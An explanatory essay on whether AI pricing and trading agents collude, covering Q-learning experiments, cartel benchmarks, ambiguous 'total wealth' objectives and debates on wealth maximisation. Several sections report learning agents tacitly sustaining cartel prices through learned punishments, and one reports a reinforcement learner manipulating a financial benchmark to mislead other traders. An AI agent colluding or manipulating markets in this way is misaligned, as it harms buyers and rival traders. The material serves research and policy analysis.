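# Would AI agents trading for different owners collude if their goal were total wealth?

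## What counts as rigging a market, and which agents are in question?

Firms increasingly use software to set prices, place bids and trade securities. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms helped to price about a third of the roughly 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015, and reports that more than 130 companies offered pricing algorithms by 2021. When several such programs meet in one market, each typically works for a different owner, the person or firm that keeps its profit. The programs may compete for customers, or they may settle on prices that enrich the owners at the customers' expense. Economists call the second outcome collusion, or algorithmic collusion when learning software reaches it without being programmed to.

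Whether agents collude should depend on their objective, meaning what their designer or user has set them to maximise. An agent's objective can cover only its owner's profit, include the profits of rival owners, or extend to the wealth of everyone in the market. One might expect an agent whose objective covers more people's wealth to collude less. Whether it does depends first on the definition of collusion, which differs among economists, lawyers and AI researchers.

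### Two kinds of agent

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learners. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have produced the highest rewards. Its designer sets its objective by choosing the reward. In the standard pricing experiments, the reward is the profit of the agent's own owner.

The most common learning algorithm in this literature is Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action, and each cell estimates the present and future profit from taking that action in that situation. After each period the program revises one cell. The new estimate is (1 − α) × the old estimate + α × (the profit just earned + δ × the value of the best action in the next situation), where α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on the future. The program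 sometimes picks an action at random, but less often as training goes on. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two sellers, each choosing among 15 prices. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table has 3,375 cells. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

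A language-model agent is a large language model that uses text and tools to pursue a goal stated in its prompt. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) notes that businesses are adopting such agents for pricing because they are easier to obtain than other models and cost much less. A Q-learner can discover high prices only by trial and error, whereas a language model has economics textbooks in its training data.

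The goal in the prompt is also looser than a reward. Developers have already shaped the model by training it on human ratings or written principles, and they often add hidden instructions of their own. Hadfield and Koh conclude that we cannot be sure what such an agent is optimising. They extend the worry to reinforcement learners, because designers cannot write a complete reward, just as lawyers cannot write a complete contract. If a prompt tells an agent to "maximise total wealth", we can learn whether it does so only from its behaviour.

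### The competitive and the cartel benchmark

Judging whether a price is too high requires a benchmark. The usual competitive benchmark is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, the set of prices at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price if the market opened just once. These prices equal cost when products are identical and sellers have equal costs, but they exceed cost when products differ somewhat, because a seller can then charge more and still keep some of its customers. The cartel benchmark is the set of prices that maximises the competing owners' combined profit, which a monopolist who owned all the sellers would choose.

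In Calvano and colleagues' market each unit costs 1 to make, and buyers can also walk away. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, who rebuilt that market, put the competitive price at about 1.473 and the cartel price at about 1.925. By the model's demand formula each seller then earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the cartel price. The collusion index places an actual outcome between the two:

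collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The measure is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the cartel benchmark. Calvano and colleagues calculate it from profits, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use prices, and the two versions agree only at 0 and 1. Two sellers who both charge 1.775 score 0.67 on price and about 0.87 on profit, because profit changes little as the price nears the cartel level. So the 70 to 90 percent in the original experiment and the average of 0.67 in the replication are closer than they look.

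### Agreement, mutual adjustment and manipulation

Sellers can reach the cartel benchmark through explicit collusion, in which they talk and agree on price or output. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives a clear example, the truck makers whom the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. Such cartels can also use software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) mentions British poster retailers who used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon.

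Tacit collusion requires no agreement or messages. The same article quotes the OECD as saying that competitors sustain it "by recognizing their mutual interdependence", while each decides its strategy independently. German petrol stations may be an example. Margins rose by 28% in local duopolies after both stations had adopted pricing software, while prices in local monopolies did not change.

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains that American law forbids competitors to agree to limit competition. He says judges describe such an agreement as a "meeting of minds", and plaintiffs have almost always needed evidence of an overt act of communication to prove one. He therefore argues that programs which learn to collude by themselves don't break current law. The American Antitrust Institute finds no consensus yet on whether existing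 antitrust law can be applied to them.

A trader can also rig a market alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which a reinforcement learner rewarded for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled other traders about the state of the market. Spoofing, in which a trader fakes demand or supply by placing orders it means to cancel, works in a similar way. This is price manipulation rather than collusion because no traders cooperate, but the other traders may lose just as much as they would from collusion.

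### High prices or enforced prices?

The definitions differ on tacit collusion. Harrington requires a reward–punishment scheme, because a government price floor would also produce high prices. In his simplest example, every firm starts with a high price and keeps it as long as all the others do, but every firm drops to the competitive price once anyone undercuts. The high price is collusive because the rivals' response makes undercutting unprofitable.

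Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition with good reason. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learners kept output below the competitive level, and so prices above it, even when they had no memory of past actions and therefore could not have punished anyone. The effect was larger without memory than with it. That looks more like a failure to learn than a cartel, and Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that optimise badly before antitrust authorities need to worry about them.

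The opposing view is that buyers pay the same either way. Bichler and colleagues (2026) quote Abada and colleagues as saying that harm comes from the prices, not from the policies that produce them. Bichler and colleagues then define algorithmic collusion by its outcome, as persistent prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. Such a definition is also easier to apply, because an authority needs only the prices and an estimate of the competitive price, and doesn't have to examine the program.

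The enforcement side can answer that the mechanism determines how long the prices last. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) partly supports this. Algorithms that keep no record of past prices reach high prices only when they reprice at nearly the same time, which is unlikely in many real markets. Collusion is much more robust among algorithms that react to the rival's current price.

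Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show how differently the two definitions can classify the same programs. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, froze them, and made one seller in each pair undercut for a single period. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the undercutter ended up worse off in 92% of pairs, as one would expect from enforcement. But when they made one seller raise its price instead, the rival still cut its price in 960 pairs, although raising a price towards the cartel level isn't cheating. They also computed the best possible plan against each frozen partner, allowing for the partner's reactions, and it earned 17.5% more on average than the program's actual play. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained. They explain that the prices last because neither program ever tries the deviation that would raise its profit. The average pair's outcome is two-thirds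 of the way to a cartel's, but almost none of the pairs meets a strict test of enforcement.

Learning software can enforce a high price. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a different learning method and found punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36% of simulations. This is the milder test, which most of the 1,024 pairs also pass. Where punishment was missing, the profitable deviations were typically worth only hundredths of a percent, so an owner had little to gain from looking for them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies similar tests to language-model agents.

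If the question is whether buyers are worse off, the outcome definition seems to me the wrong thing to argue with.

Enforcement matters instead for working out what would bring the prices down. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their frozen programs with programs from other training runs, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

### Agents whose interests already coincide

Agreements and punishments both counter each seller's incentive to cheat. In Calvano and colleagues' market, if one seller holds the cartel price of 1.925, the other maximizes its profit for that period by cutting its price to about 1.66, which raises that profit from 0.337 to 0.412. An agent that serves only its owner therefore has a reason to make that cut, and the cartel price will hold only if something deters it.

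If both agents instead maximize joint profit, neither has a reason to undercut, because the same price cut lowers the rival's profit from 0.337 to about 0.201 and their combined profit from 0.675 to 0.612. They can hold the cartel price without an agreement or a threat, and an investigator who looked for messages or price wars would find none. Harrington's definition, read literally, does not cover them, and neither does a law that requires agreement between the agents. The outcome definition could also miss them if it excludes results that humans designed the software to produce, since whoever chose a joint-profit objective arguably did that.

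Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion broadly enough to cover this case, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They say it may be hard to ascribe intent to simple trading programs, and that the line between explicit and tacit collusion may blur for agents that communicate in ways unlike ours. They also don't require the parties to have a reason to compete, so agents with complementary interests can collude too if their cooperation is undesirable. Hammond and colleagues describe such agents as jointly misaligned, meaning that what the agents pursue together conflicts with what people want from them.

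A definition this wide requires someone to say which cooperation is unwanted. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem and regard it as unsolved. Suppose that two agents with a shared objective pass each customer to whichever owner can serve that customer more cheaply. They cooperate as closely as any cartel, and the customers may well gain. If the same two agents hold the price at 1.925, the customers lose. The agents' objective and willingness to cooperate are the same in both cases, so the cases have to be distinguished by their effect on people outside the arrangement and by how much weight those people's losses receive.

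## Whose wealth is "total wealth"?

An instruction to maximise "total wealth" does not settle whether the customers' losses count. The person who writes it could mean any of four things:

- owner profit, the profit of the agent's own owner;
- joint profit, the profits of the competing owners added together;
- wealth at market prices, meaning everybody's money and goods, with each good counted at the price its buyer paid;
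- total surplus, which is joint profit plus consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay, minus what they paid).

Wealth at market prices and total surplus both include the buyers. But an agent that maximises wealth at market prices charges the cartel price, as a small example shows.

### A market with two sellers

Two sellers offer an identical product, and each decides how many units to bring to market. The price then settles at 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity, so that buyers take everything on offer. Each unit costs 10 to make. This kind of model comes from Cournot's 1838 French book, *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, which used the example of two owners of neighbouring mineral springs. The journal *Competition Policy International* reprinted the book's chapter on competition in 2008.

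The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations chose prices. If their products were identical, competing on price would bring the price down to cost. A seller who chooses a quantity instead takes the rival's quantity as given and knows that each extra unit lowers the price of all its other units. It therefore stops adding units while the price is still well above cost.

Suppose first that each agent maximises its own owner's profit. If the sellers bring q₁ and q₂ units, the first earns (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, because the margin on each unit is the price minus 10. Its best quantity is (90 − q₂)/2, and the rival's is (90 − q₁)/2. Both hold only when each seller brings 30 units. The price is then 40 and each owner earns 900. If one seller switched to 29 or 31 units while the other stayed at 30, it would earn 899. Buyers value the first unit at nearly 100 and the sixtieth at 40, but they pay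 40 for every unit, so consumer surplus is ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800.

Agents that maximise joint profit, (90 − Q) × Q, choose a total quantity of Q = 45. The price rises to 55 and the owners together earn 2,025, though either seller could then earn more for itself by selling extra units. Consumer surplus falls to 1,012.5.

Making another unit raises total surplus as long as some buyer values it at more than the 10 it costs. That is true up to Q = 90, where the price is 10. At that price the owners make no profit, and the buyers receive the whole surplus of 4,050.

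| Objective | Quantity | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner profit | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Joint profit | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
| Wealth at market prices | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
| Total surplus | 90 | 10 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |

When the sellers move from competition to the cartel outcome, the owners gain 225 and the buyers lose 787.5. Most of the buyers' loss is a transfer of 675 to the owners, because buyers pay 15 more for each of the 45 units they still buy. But the sellers also stop making 15 units that buyers valued at between 40 and 55 and that cost 10 each to make, which destroys 562.5 of value.

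One formula covers most of these cases:

objective = own profit + w × rival's profit + θ × consumer surplus

The rival weight, w, is the value the agent puts on a dollar of a rival's profit, and the consumer weight, θ, is the value it puts on a dollar of consumer surplus. Both are 0 for an agent that maximises its owner's profit. An agent that maximises joint profit has a w of 1 and a θ of 0, so it values rivals' profit as much as its owner's but ignores customers. For an agent that maximises total surplus, both weights are 1.

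### "Total" over what?

A user might instead ask for "total profit", which is also ambiguous. It can mean both owners' combined profit or one owner's profit summed over time. In the duopoly, one owner's total profit over twelve periods of ordinary competition is 12 × 900 = 10,800. An agent that maximises this sum may give up some profit today to earn more later, but it still works for one owner.

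"Total wealth" has the same problem. Hadfield and Koh's agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million, so the total it maximises is the balance of a single account. That is arguably the most natural reading of "total wealth" in a trading prompt, because account statements commonly use "total" for cash plus holdings.

Researchers may not be able to tell from the agents' behaviour how they interpreted "total". Suppose a developer tells two agents to maximise total profit and each brings 22.5 units to market. Both may have taken "total" to include the rival owner's profit, or each may have served only its own owner and held back because it expected the other to do the same. The price is 55 either way. Researchers studying whether self-interested agents collude therefore need to write "your owner's profit" in the prompt. Otherwise, they may be testing whether agents obey an instruction to maximise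 joint profit.

### Why market prices lead back to the cartel

If the developer does mean everyone's wealth, the agent must add up the wealth of both owners and all the buyers, so it needs a value for the goods sold. The sale price is the obvious choice because it is recorded in every transaction.

A buyer who pays 55 for a unit has 55 less in money and owns something that counts as 55 in goods. Her wealth hasn't changed. It wouldn't have changed at a price of 40 or 10 either, and it makes no difference whether she would have paid 56 for the unit or 95. Buyers as a group break even whatever the agents do, so the only wealth that the agents can add is the sellers' revenue minus their costs:

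change in everyone's wealth = (price × Q − price × Q) + (price × Q − 10 × Q) = joint profit

The first bracket is the buyers' gain, which is always zero. An agent that maximises this sum brings 45 units to market and charges 55, as a cartel would. In the earlier formula, the developer meant to set θ to 1 but has in effect set it to 0.

By this measure, the cartel outcome adds 2,025 to everyone's combined wealth, ordinary competition adds 1,800, and selling at cost adds nothing. Total surplus ranks them in the opposite order. So the developer could see recorded wealth rise throughout training while the buyers became worse off.

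Small changes to the accounting don't solve the problem. If the agent counts the market value of the goods sold without subtracting costs, it maximises (100 − Q) × Q. It then chooses to sell 50 units at a price of 50, which is still fewer units than two selfish competitors would produce.

Fixing the value of each unit in advance, say at 40, removes the reward for scarcity but leads the agent to supply too much. Every unit seems to add 30, however many there are. The agent therefore supplies 100 units and lets the price fall to zero, although buyers value the last ten at less than they cost to make. Total surplus is 4,000, close to the maximum, but this depends on the fixed value being above cost. With a fixed value of 9, the agent would supply nothing. No single price can represent the valuations of different buyers, which range from 100 down to zero. Total surplus uses those separate valuations,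 but an agent usually can't observe them, so total surplus is harder to use as a goal in practice.

### Lauderdale's paradox

James Maitland, Earl of Lauderdale, made the same point about whole nations in his *Inquiry into the Nature and Origin of Public Wealth* of 1804. According to *On the Bicentennial of the other "Inquiry"*, the book is largely a critique of Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* throughout. Lauderdale objected to measuring a nation's wealth by adding up private fortunes, as William Petty had done to arrive at £250 million for 1664.

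Lauderdale objected that a thing has a price only if it is scarce as well as useful. He imagined a country with plenty of clean water and a man who proposes to enrich it by making the water scarce. The wells would then have a price, so the sum of private riches would rise by their value, even though people would have less water to drink. Lauderdale therefore defined public wealth as everything that people desire as useful or delightful, and private riches as the part of it that is scarce.

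He illustrated the gap with grain, using an old estimate of how prices respond to bad harvests. A normal harvest of 300 quarters sells for £300. If three-tenths of the crop fails, the price rises by 160%, and the remaining 210 quarters sell for £546. On another estimate, a harvest one-tenth larger than usual halves the price, so 330 quarters sell for £165. Anyone who measured wealth at market prices would have to count the crop failure as a gain and the good harvest as a loss.

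The effect is milder in the duopoly, where the market value of the goods rises from 2,400 to 2,475 when the sellers cut output from 60 units to 45.

Lauderdale saw that sellers could cause such shortages on purpose. He repeated a report that the Dutch burned spices after fertile seasons and paid islanders to strip the blossoms from nutmeg trees. Virginia's tobacco planters limited how much they grew and agreed to burn part of the crop in plentiful years. In his view, "nothing but the impossibility of general combination protects the public wealth" from private greed. "Combination" was the word then for collusion, and he thought it was rare because many producers find it hard to act together. Software that coordinates easily would weaken that protection.

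Lauderdale went too far when he claimed that, with one exception, any rise in riches caused by a change in quantity proves a fall in public wealth. If the two sellers had been bringing only 30 units at a price of 70, an increase to 45 would raise the market value of the goods from 2,100 to 2,475 and also help the buyers. Scarcity raises market value only when buyers cut back little as the price rises. Lauderdale gave evidence of this himself when he observed that grain and meat had sometimes risen fiftyfold in price, while luxuries had hardly ever doubled or tripled. So an agent that maximises wealth at market prices has most to gain from restricting the supply of things that people can least do without.

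In another of his examples, the first year of a war could cut the market value of Britain's national debt by a fifth, or about £100 million, while the stockholders went on receiving the same interest and the country's land stayed as it was. Conversely, agents can raise everyone's recorded wealth without producing anything if they push up the price of an asset that everyone already holds, even though one side's gain in a financial trade is often the other's loss.

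### Is wealth worth maximising?

Lauderdale's definition of public wealth provides no common unit for adding grain to water. Total surplus does, because it measures everything by what people would pay. In the 1970s Richard Posner, an American legal scholar and later a federal judge, proposed that courts should maximise wealth in roughly this sense. In *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization* (1982), a review of Posner's book on the subject, the Stanford economist Peter Hammond explains that the principle is based on willingness to pay. Posner's "wealth" is therefore much closer to total surplus than to wealth at market prices. A judge who followed him would condemn the duopoly's cartel because it destroys 562.5 of value.

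In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that an increase in this kind of wealth is in itself an improvement. In his main example, Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensation. Social wealth rises by $1, but Dworkin saw nothing better about the result. The gain is still $1 in his second version, where Derek is poor and sick and would sell the book only because he needs medicine, while Amartya is rich and will probably never read it.

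Posner replied in *The Value of Wealth* (1980), defending wealth maximisation as an explanation of many common-law rules and as "an ethically attractive guide to social policy".

Agents could carry out something like the tyrant's transfer by charging each buyer a different price. Suppose the two agents in the duopoly learn what every buyer would pay and charge exactly that. They sell 90 units, because each brings in at least its cost. Total surplus is 4,050, the same as when the price was 10, but now the owners receive all of it and the buyers none. An agent that maximises total surplus is indifferent between these two outcomes. Compared with ordinary competition, personalised pricing raises total surplus by 450, while the buyers lose 1,800.

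Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, a standard one in economics, such a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The owners gain 2,250, so they could repay the 1,800 the buyers lose and keep 450, though the test doesn't require them to pay anything.

Dworkin's example seems to refute the view that wealth is an end in itself. It is a weaker objection to using total surplus as a practical measure of harm in an ordinary product market, especially where buyers and owners are about equally rich. It also doesn't justify a cartel that charges everyone 55, because that cartel both takes money from buyers and reduces total surplus.

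### Whose dollars count?

Willingness to pay depends on having money. A rich buyer might pay 90 for a unit on a whim, while a poor buyer who needs it can offer only 30. If the agents don't sell to the poor buyer, total surplus falls by only 20.

Posner accepted the extreme form of this result. Hammond quotes him as saying that people who cannot earn enough to support themselves get no say in how society uses its resources, unless someone with money cares about them. Posner also rejected theories that ask which rules people would choose before they knew their own abilities, because this "opens the door to the claims of the nonproductive". Hammond finds the position honest but unacceptable, and compares its treatment of such people to the treatment of old sheep that no longer give good wool. He prefers a version of utilitarianism that compares people's welfare directly and gives no weight to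 cruel or envious preferences, but admits he hasn't worked out the details.

The measure also has a logical weakness. Hammond points out that economists have known since 1941 that the Kaldor–Hicks test can rank A above B and also B above A. This can happen when a change is large enough to shift relative prices, which makes some people richer and others poorer and so alters what each would pay. The problem does not arise in the duopoly, because buyers' valuations there are assumed not to depend on their wealth. One remedy is to measure everyone's willingness to pay from a fixed starting point, but Hammond thinks this is impractical because people would have to remember what they would have paid many changes ago. Glick and Lozada, economists at the University of Utah, call the surplus approach even more deficient than Kaldor–Hicks.

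Posner thought critics had exaggerated the inconsistency, because most legal changes move prices too little to matter. Hammond replied that this was an empirical question and that Posner had offered no figures. Posner's answer looks reasonable for two agents selling one ordinary product, but it would be weaker for agents that set prices across much of an economy.

Even a consistent measure of wealth must specify whose wealth it counts. Hammond criticises Posner for dealing with the conflict between national and world wealth in a footnote, where Posner asserts that most trade restrictions hurt both sides. Hammond answers that this is untrue in many cases of monopoly power, and the duopoly is one of them. If both owners live in one country and all the buyers live abroad, an agent that maximises its own country's total surplus counts only the owners' profit, so it chooses 45 units and charges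 55. If half of the consumer surplus goes to buyers at home, the same agent chooses 60 units at a price of 40, as two entirely selfish competitors would.

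## Why would agents that serve only their own owners collude?

If the market opens only once, two selfish sellers compete and end up selling a total of 60 units at a price of 40. But most sellers meet repeatedly, so each can base its next move on the other's last one. This gives even a selfish seller a reason to sell less.

### What a cheat gains and loses

In the duopoly's cartel, each seller brings 22.5 units and earns 1,012.5. If seller B keeps to 22.5 units, seller A's most profitable quantity is (90 − 22.5)/2 = 33.75 units. The extra units lower the price to 43.75, but A still earns more than it did in the cartel, and B earns less.

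| Situation | A's units | B's units | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the cartel | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| A cheats | 33.75 | 22.5 | 43.75 | 1,139 | 759 |
| Both compete | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |

Suppose the market opens every period with no known end, and both sellers follow the rule in Harrington's example, which economists call grim trigger. Under this rule, if either seller departs from 22.5 units, both bring 30 in every later period. Cheating then earns A an extra 126.5625 once and costs it 112.5 in each period after that.

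The comparison depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar earned next period, which is also the weight on the future in the Q-learning formula. The later losses are worth 112.5 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, and that sum equals 112.5 × δ/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if

126.5625 ≤ 112.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

This requires little patience. An owner who discounts profits by 5% a year and whose software reprices every hour has a δ above 0.99999. The threat would deter an otherwise patient seller even if the market had a 47% chance of closing for good after each period. Sellers in a less ambitious cartel need even less patience. If each sells 27 units, the price is 46, each earns 972, and a δ of 0.22 is enough.

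Slow detection is a bigger obstacle. If B needs five periods to notice, A collects the extra profit five times, and the condition becomes δ⁵ ≥ 9/17, or δ ≥ 0.88. A closing date that both sellers know in advance removes the deterrent. In the last period, neither has future profit to lose, so both compete. Because they will compete then whatever they do now, they also have no reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

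B must also be willing to carry out the threat, and it is, because 30 units is its most profitable response to A's 30. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021), a critical review of the early literature, describes a harsher grim trigger that permanently cuts the price to cost. In the duopoly, a δ of 1/9 would then be enough to deter cheating. But each seller would be bringing 45 units to market at no profit, and either could earn about 506 by cutting back to 22.5. The threat is therefore hard to believe unless something else rewards the sellers for carrying it out.

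Dorner also points out that some punishment is ordinary competition. If A brings 33.75 units, B's most profitable reply is about 28 units, which already reduces A's profit to 949. An observer who sees B expand can't tell from this alone whether B is enforcing a cartel or just choosing its most profitable reply.

So selfish sellers can sustain a cartel. But they can also compete forever, because bringing 30 units every period is each seller's best plan if the other does the same, however patient they are. Patient players can sustain many outcomes, including competition and collusion, a general result known as the folk theorem. The goal of owner profit doesn't determine which outcome occurs. Frick describes algorithmic pricing as a way of selecting among them, so the outcome depends on how the agents learn.

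### How trial and error can produce a punishment

The Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' experiment had a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 and exchanged no messages. A run ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods, which took 850,000 periods on average at mid-range settings. Over the 1,000 runs of the main experiment, the collusion index, measured on profit, averaged 0.85.

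The learning formula includes only the profit just earned and the value of the situation that follows, with no term for a rival or a threat. Suppose both programs have been charging 1.78, a price many pairs settled on. If A undercuts, its profit rises for one period, and the next situation in its table is "A low, B at 1.78". If B usually answers that situation with a low price, A earns little there, and through the δ term this low value reduces A's estimate for undercutting. Once that estimate falls below the one for staying at 1.78, A stops undercutting.

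Collusion can't emerge at the start of training, when the programs pick nearly all their prices at random. A rival pricing at random doesn't respond to a price cut, so, as Frick notes, a collusive strategy can't be the best reply to it. Prices in these simulations first fall towards the competitive level, then climb later, when the programs experiment less.

To see what the trained programs had learned, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller in each pair to make the price cut that was most profitable for a single period, then let both choose freely again. The rival cut its price too. Most pairs were back at their old prices after five to seven periods, and in more than 95% of cases the seller forced to cut ended up worse off. When the starting price was 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the cut, and the seller forced to cut lost 3 to 4% of its discounted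 profit on average.

After a small price cut, both programs went below the cut price in the following period. If prices had only been drifting back to their earlier level, they would have started to rise. Harsher punishment was also correlated with higher profit across the learning settings (0.76).

None of the programs learned grim trigger, a strategy that permanently punishes any undercutting. Calvano and colleagues explain that a program that experiments will eventually undercut by accident, and a permanent punishment would then trap both sellers at low prices. Only strategies with temporary punishments can keep prices high during training.

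### High prices without a threat

Two programs can also charge high prices because neither has learned that undercutting the other is profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this spurious collusion and count only enforced high prices as genuine collusion.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that spurious collusion can arise by chance. Every cell in both programs' tables starts at zero. Suppose both sellers happen to charge the same high price in every period of the experimental phase. The cell for that price then holds a positive number while the others still hold zero, so when experimentation ends, both programs keep choosing that price forever. They never undercut, so they never learn what undercutting would earn. Because the proof relies on one improbable run of choices, it shows that such lock-in is possible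 but not how common it is. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance during the experimental phase decides which price the programs keep.

Software can make this failure much more likely. Some programs start by greatly overestimating the profit from every price, a method known as optimistic initialisation. Whenever such a program tries a price, it earns less than it estimated, so it lowers that estimate and moves on to another price. It experiments without ever choosing at random. But if a price does badly early on, perhaps because the rival happened to be cheaper that period, the program may not try it again.

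In a 2023 study, Calvano and colleagues compared optimistic starting values with random experimentation. Two sellers offered identical products that cost 1 to make, and buyers would pay up to 2. In the first test, the programs had no memory of past prices, so they could not punish each other. The only equilibrium was then for both to charge about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs that experimented at random almost always settled on that price, while those with optimistic starting values settled well above cost.

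The researchers then restored the memory but set δ close to zero, so that future punishment could not affect the programs' choices. The optimistic programs still charged high prices, while those that experimented at random competed, even though they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit when δ was high. The patient programs that had experimented at random also retaliated against forced price cuts, but the optimistic programs without memory or patience did not.

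The original 2020 experiment passes similar checks. In Calvano and colleagues' market, grim trigger could sustain the cartel price only if δ was at least about 0.40. When they reduced δ to 0.35, the index fell from over 0.80 to 0.16, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one may account for up to 0.12 of the remaining 0.16. The index rose slightly again at still lower values of δ, which doesn't match the theory, and they attribute this to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

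It is less certain how close the programs come to a true equilibrium. In about half of Calvano and colleagues' runs, each program's play was the best possible reply to the other's, and the average program lost only 0.2% of its potential value. The average loss didn't exceed 1.2% at any setting they tried, which is hard to reconcile with the 17.5% gain that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found available. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that the programs punish a rival for raising its price, but this is weaker evidence against genuine collusion. Grim trigger does the same, as the 2023 study points out, though it calls the behaviour puzzling in programs that learn by trial and error.

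### Programs that make the same mistakes together

Identical programs may also keep prices high because they learn in similar ways at the same time. Calvano and colleagues describe work by Banchio and Mantegazza on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When Q-learners without memory experimented little, some pairs kept alternating between cooperation and defection, although they should have learned to defect. Each program updates its estimate of one action's value at a time, and the estimate for defecting changes faster than the one for cooperating. Because both programs make nearly the same errors at the same time, they can keep returning to cooperation together.

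Q-learners aren't the only programs that can learn in step. Bichler and colleagues tested bandit algorithms, which keep a running estimate of the profit from each price but ignore rivals' past prices. Most settled at or next to the competitive price, and Bichler and colleagues proved that one large class of them must do so in several standard markets. The exception was a method called UCB, which adds a bonus to the estimate for any price it has seldom tried, then picks the price with the highest total. UCB makes no random choices, so two copies that see nearly the same profits experiment with the same prices at the same time. As a result, neither copy finds out what it would earn by charging less than the other.

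This kind of coordination is fragile. When Bichler and colleagues paired UCB with a different algorithm, prices quickly fell to the competitive level. With more than three sellers, the effect shrank considerably even when all of them used UCB.

### Can agents learn this fast enough to matter?

If sellers repriced every hour, 850,000 periods would take about 97 years, longer than any firm would wait or most products would last. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but note that they chose algorithms that learn slowly by design and that prices start to rise much earlier than the programs settle.

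Frick (2026) tests whether a more modern method, soft actor-critic, is faster. It trains two neural networks: a critic that estimates the profit from any price in any situation, and an actor that chooses prices the critic rates highly. After trying a price of 1.60, the critic also adjusts its estimates for nearby prices such as 1.61, which a Q-learner does not do. The method also varies its prices more in situations where it is less certain which price is best.

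Frick ran 100 pairs of these programs in Calvano and colleagues' market. After about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly prices, some pairs had learned to punish price cuts. The rival typically matched a cut for one period, and then both sellers raised their prices in small steps. In one typical pair, the sellers raised their prices again after small cuts but stayed near the competitive price after large ones. Of the cuts that had been unprofitable, 83% remained so when Frick repeated them for five periods in a row.

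However, the results are much weaker than the Q-learners'. The collusion index averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Two sellers who picked prices at random from the permitted range would score 0.40, because most of that range lies above the competitive price. The profits alone are therefore poor evidence of collusion.

The forced price cuts are better evidence, but a cut can fail to pay even if no rival punishes it. After 10,000 periods, 41% of cuts failed to pay, but prices were still near the competitive level then, so undercutting could gain little anyway. The share fell to 29% and then rose to 36% by the end of training. This fits Frick's account that some pairs learned to punish later, though the margins of error are wide enough to leave some doubt about the rise.

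Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another modern learning method. It reached high prices faster than the other methods in these experiments, raising the index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices change hourly. But the collusion was spurious, because these programs charged high prices whatever the rival did, and any competitor could have undercut them without retaliation.

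Even six years seems longer than it took in practice. Margins at the German petrol stations took a couple of years to rise. Frick leaves open whether the stations' software learned by anything like random trial and error.

### What happens when the rival is a stranger?

Owners could avoid the wait by training their agents in a simulated market first, but each agent would then have to collude with a rival it had not trained against. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) tested this with Q-learners in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. In training, the index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. The researchers then stopped the programs from learning and paired each with one from a different training run. Nothing else about the market changed, yet average profits fell to the competitive level and stayed there. Lopes de Moraes and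 De Losso later found a nearly as steep drop when they re-paired their own programs.

Each program had learned to cooperate with one particular partner. Two pairs could settle on the same high price and still respond differently to a price cut, so a move that restored cooperation in one pair might start a price war in another. People could talk through such a misunderstanding, but these programs could only react to prices.

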